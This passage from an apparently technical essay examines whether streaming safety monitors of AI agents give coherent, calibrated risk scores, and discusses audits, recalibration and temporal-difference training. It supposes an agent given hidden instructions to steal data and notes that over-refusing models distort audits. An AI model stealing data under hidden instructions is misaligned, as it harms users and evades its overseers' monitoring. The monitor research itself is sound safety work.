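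An audit of a single prefix needs more continuations. In the 0.10 example, a coherent score of 0.308 moves to 0.64 or 0.10 at the next chunk, so the average next score has a standard error of 0.066 over 16 continuations and 0.026 over 100. Running 100 continuations to the end and averaging their labels instead takes more compute and is less precise, with a standard error of 0.046.

However, a coherent monitor can fail this check if the agent has a fixed property hidden from the monitor. Suppose the agent received hidden instructions to steal data, and the monitor's score after one warning sign is 0.308, which is correct. Every continuation comes from the same bad agent, which produces another sign 80% of the time, so the next scores average 0.53. For a good agent with the same current score, they average 0.21. The next scores average 0.308 only across the full mix of agents that reach this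 score, 30.8% of which are bad.

The auditor can therefore judge a single prefix only when the uncertainty is about what the agent will happen to do next. When it is about what kind of agent this is, the auditor has to resample from many transcripts with similar scores. The continuations must also come from the agent the monitor watches. Kavumba and colleagues warn that a model that refuses too often will make every prefix look safer than it is.

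### Repairs that leave the monitor as it is

Recalibrating at each prefix length can correct overreaction and underreaction, because neither changes how a monitor ranks transcripts of the same length. It can't correct faults that do change the ranking, such as base-rate neglect. For example, a monitor with base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) that starts at 0.10 reports 0.35 after two warning signs and then a clean chunk, but 0.52 after two clean chunks and then a warning sign. The correct scores are 0.308 and 0.027, so the monitor ranks the two transcripts in the wrong order, and a recalibration that preserves its ranking can't fix that.

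The adjustment may also have to be more flexible than a single setting. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studied models that score partial solutions to mathematics problems, and found that these models often overestimated the chance of a correct answer. Temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme by the same factor, did not correct this adequately. The researchers instead generated continuations from each partial solution, counted how many were correct, and retrained the scoring model's final layer to predict the range of likely success rates. This left a small calibration error, but they did not test whether changes in the score were predictable.

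Removing the earlier score from the prompt is the most direct way to prevent anchoring, and a monitor that rereads everything loses no information as a result. The warning and the step-by-step reasoning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tried were less reliable. A monitor like Judge B can't drop its old score, because that number is its only record of earlier events. Its developers could pass forward a list of the events it has already counted, so that it can identify the log as a repeat.

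Averaging several readings would make Judge A steadier. It would do nothing for Judge B, whose readings all contain the same error.

### Training each prediction towards the next

Developers who can retrain a classifier can build the martingale property into its training. The usual approach trains the prediction at every prefix towards the transcript's final label. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, instead train each prefix's prediction towards the model's own prediction at the next prefix. They use the true label only for the complete text, and over many rounds of training its influence spreads back to earlier prefixes. The idea comes from temporal-difference learning, which estimates future rewards in reinforcement learning.

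Their general version mixes the two kinds of target. For a text of T tokens with label y, the target for the prediction p_t is

z_t = λ^(T−t) × y + (1−λ) × (p_{t+1} + λp_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t−1) × p_T).

The target is the final label when λ = 1 and the next prediction when λ = 0. On full texts, λ values between 0.8 and 0.98 worked best, giving an average lookahead of about 5 to 50 tokens.

Training on the final label is also correct in the long run, but it uses data less efficiently. Suppose a rare command appears in five training transcripts, each time leading to a common situation that occurs in 500. Label training estimates the command's risk from five outcomes, while temporal-difference training can estimate the common situation's risk from all 500 and pass that estimate back to the command. Maystre and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting with W possible situations at each step,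 temporal-difference training makes the expected squared error of an early estimate W times smaller.

They tested the method on film reviews, news stories, newsgroup posts and medical abstracts, measuring accuracy after four tokens, after 16 and on the full text. It was more accurate than label training in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The gains were largest early on, when accuracy on newsgroup posts after four tokens rose from 27.7% to 33.4%. In a separate test on mathematics problems, a classifier ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time after reading eight tokens of each.

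These results show that early predictions improved, but not that the changes between predictions are unpredictable. Maystre and colleagues found that successive predictions were closer together than under label training, but this measures the size of the changes, and a coherent score sometimes has to change a lot. The largest classifier they trained had 1.3 billion parameters, and none of the texts was an agent transcript.

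Another option is to use StreamGuard's training targets, which are estimated from sampled continuations of each prefix. On a set of 813 unsafe responses, StreamGuard missed 4.9%, compared with 7.9% for a classifier trained to detect the point at which a response has become unsafe. A classifier trained with the final label on every prefix also learns the correct average if it has enough data, because openings such as "The" appear in both safe and unsafe responses. Kavumba and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that this labeling wrongly marks such openings as unsafe. Continuations give a less noisy target than final labels, but 16 per prefix are few when harm is rare. If the true risk is 1%, about 85% of prefixes will have no harmful continuation among the 16.

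### Training that builds in drift

Other methods for training streaming classifiers work against coherence. *ADTGuard* (2026) lists several ways developers train token scores on whole-response labels, including running maximums and smoothing. These methods can make good alarms, but they change what the score means.

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to score the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and the last ten according to the response's label. In between, the training penalises any change in the score, with an extra penalty for falls because a response that has become harmful cannot become safe again. The target is therefore whether the response has been harmful so far. A coherent probability that the response will be harmful by the end can't rise without ever falling, because its expected change is zero.

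Ant Group's SingProbe, the token-by-token monitor described earlier, builds in drift less directly. Its training gives more weight to the tokens in each response that look risky. The harmless opening of an unsafe response therefore gets little weight, while a similar opening in a safe response gets more. Ant Group intends this, to stop the final label from pushing harmless openings towards "unsafe". But suppose an opening leads to harm 10% of the time, and the unsafe examples get a tenth of the weight of the safe ones. The classifier will learn a score of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 0.011, instead of 0.10, and its average score must then rise later to match the labels.

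### The score that never moves

Developers who optimise for coherence alone may get the constant score described earlier, which is coherent but useless. In Maystre and colleagues' method with λ = 0, a classifier that always reports 0 scores perfectly on every term that compares successive predictions. Only the final-label term penalises it, and that is one of sixty terms in a sixty-chunk transcript. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) considers directly minimising the distance between the scores of neighbouring prefixes, but uses a loss that also trains the scores to separate better answers from worse ones.

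Calibration error does not reveal a constant score either, as Park and colleagues note, so the auditor should report how often the score changes. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), 67.3% of reported belief changes over 7,200 trials were exactly zero. Updates looked too small overall, partly because the results mixed reports that did not move with reports that did. Looking only at the nonzero changes helps describe such a mixture, but it is not a valid coherence test because it selects changes by their result.

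The Brier score is a better check if the auditor compares it with the score for always reporting 0.10, which is 0.09 when one transcript in ten is bad. After the log, Judge A scores 0.078 and Judge B scores 0.104. Freezing Judge B at 0.10 would therefore make it coherent and improve its Brier score, but it could no longer tell bad transcripts from good ones. A repaired monitor should pass the coherence tests on new transcripts and also score below 0.09.
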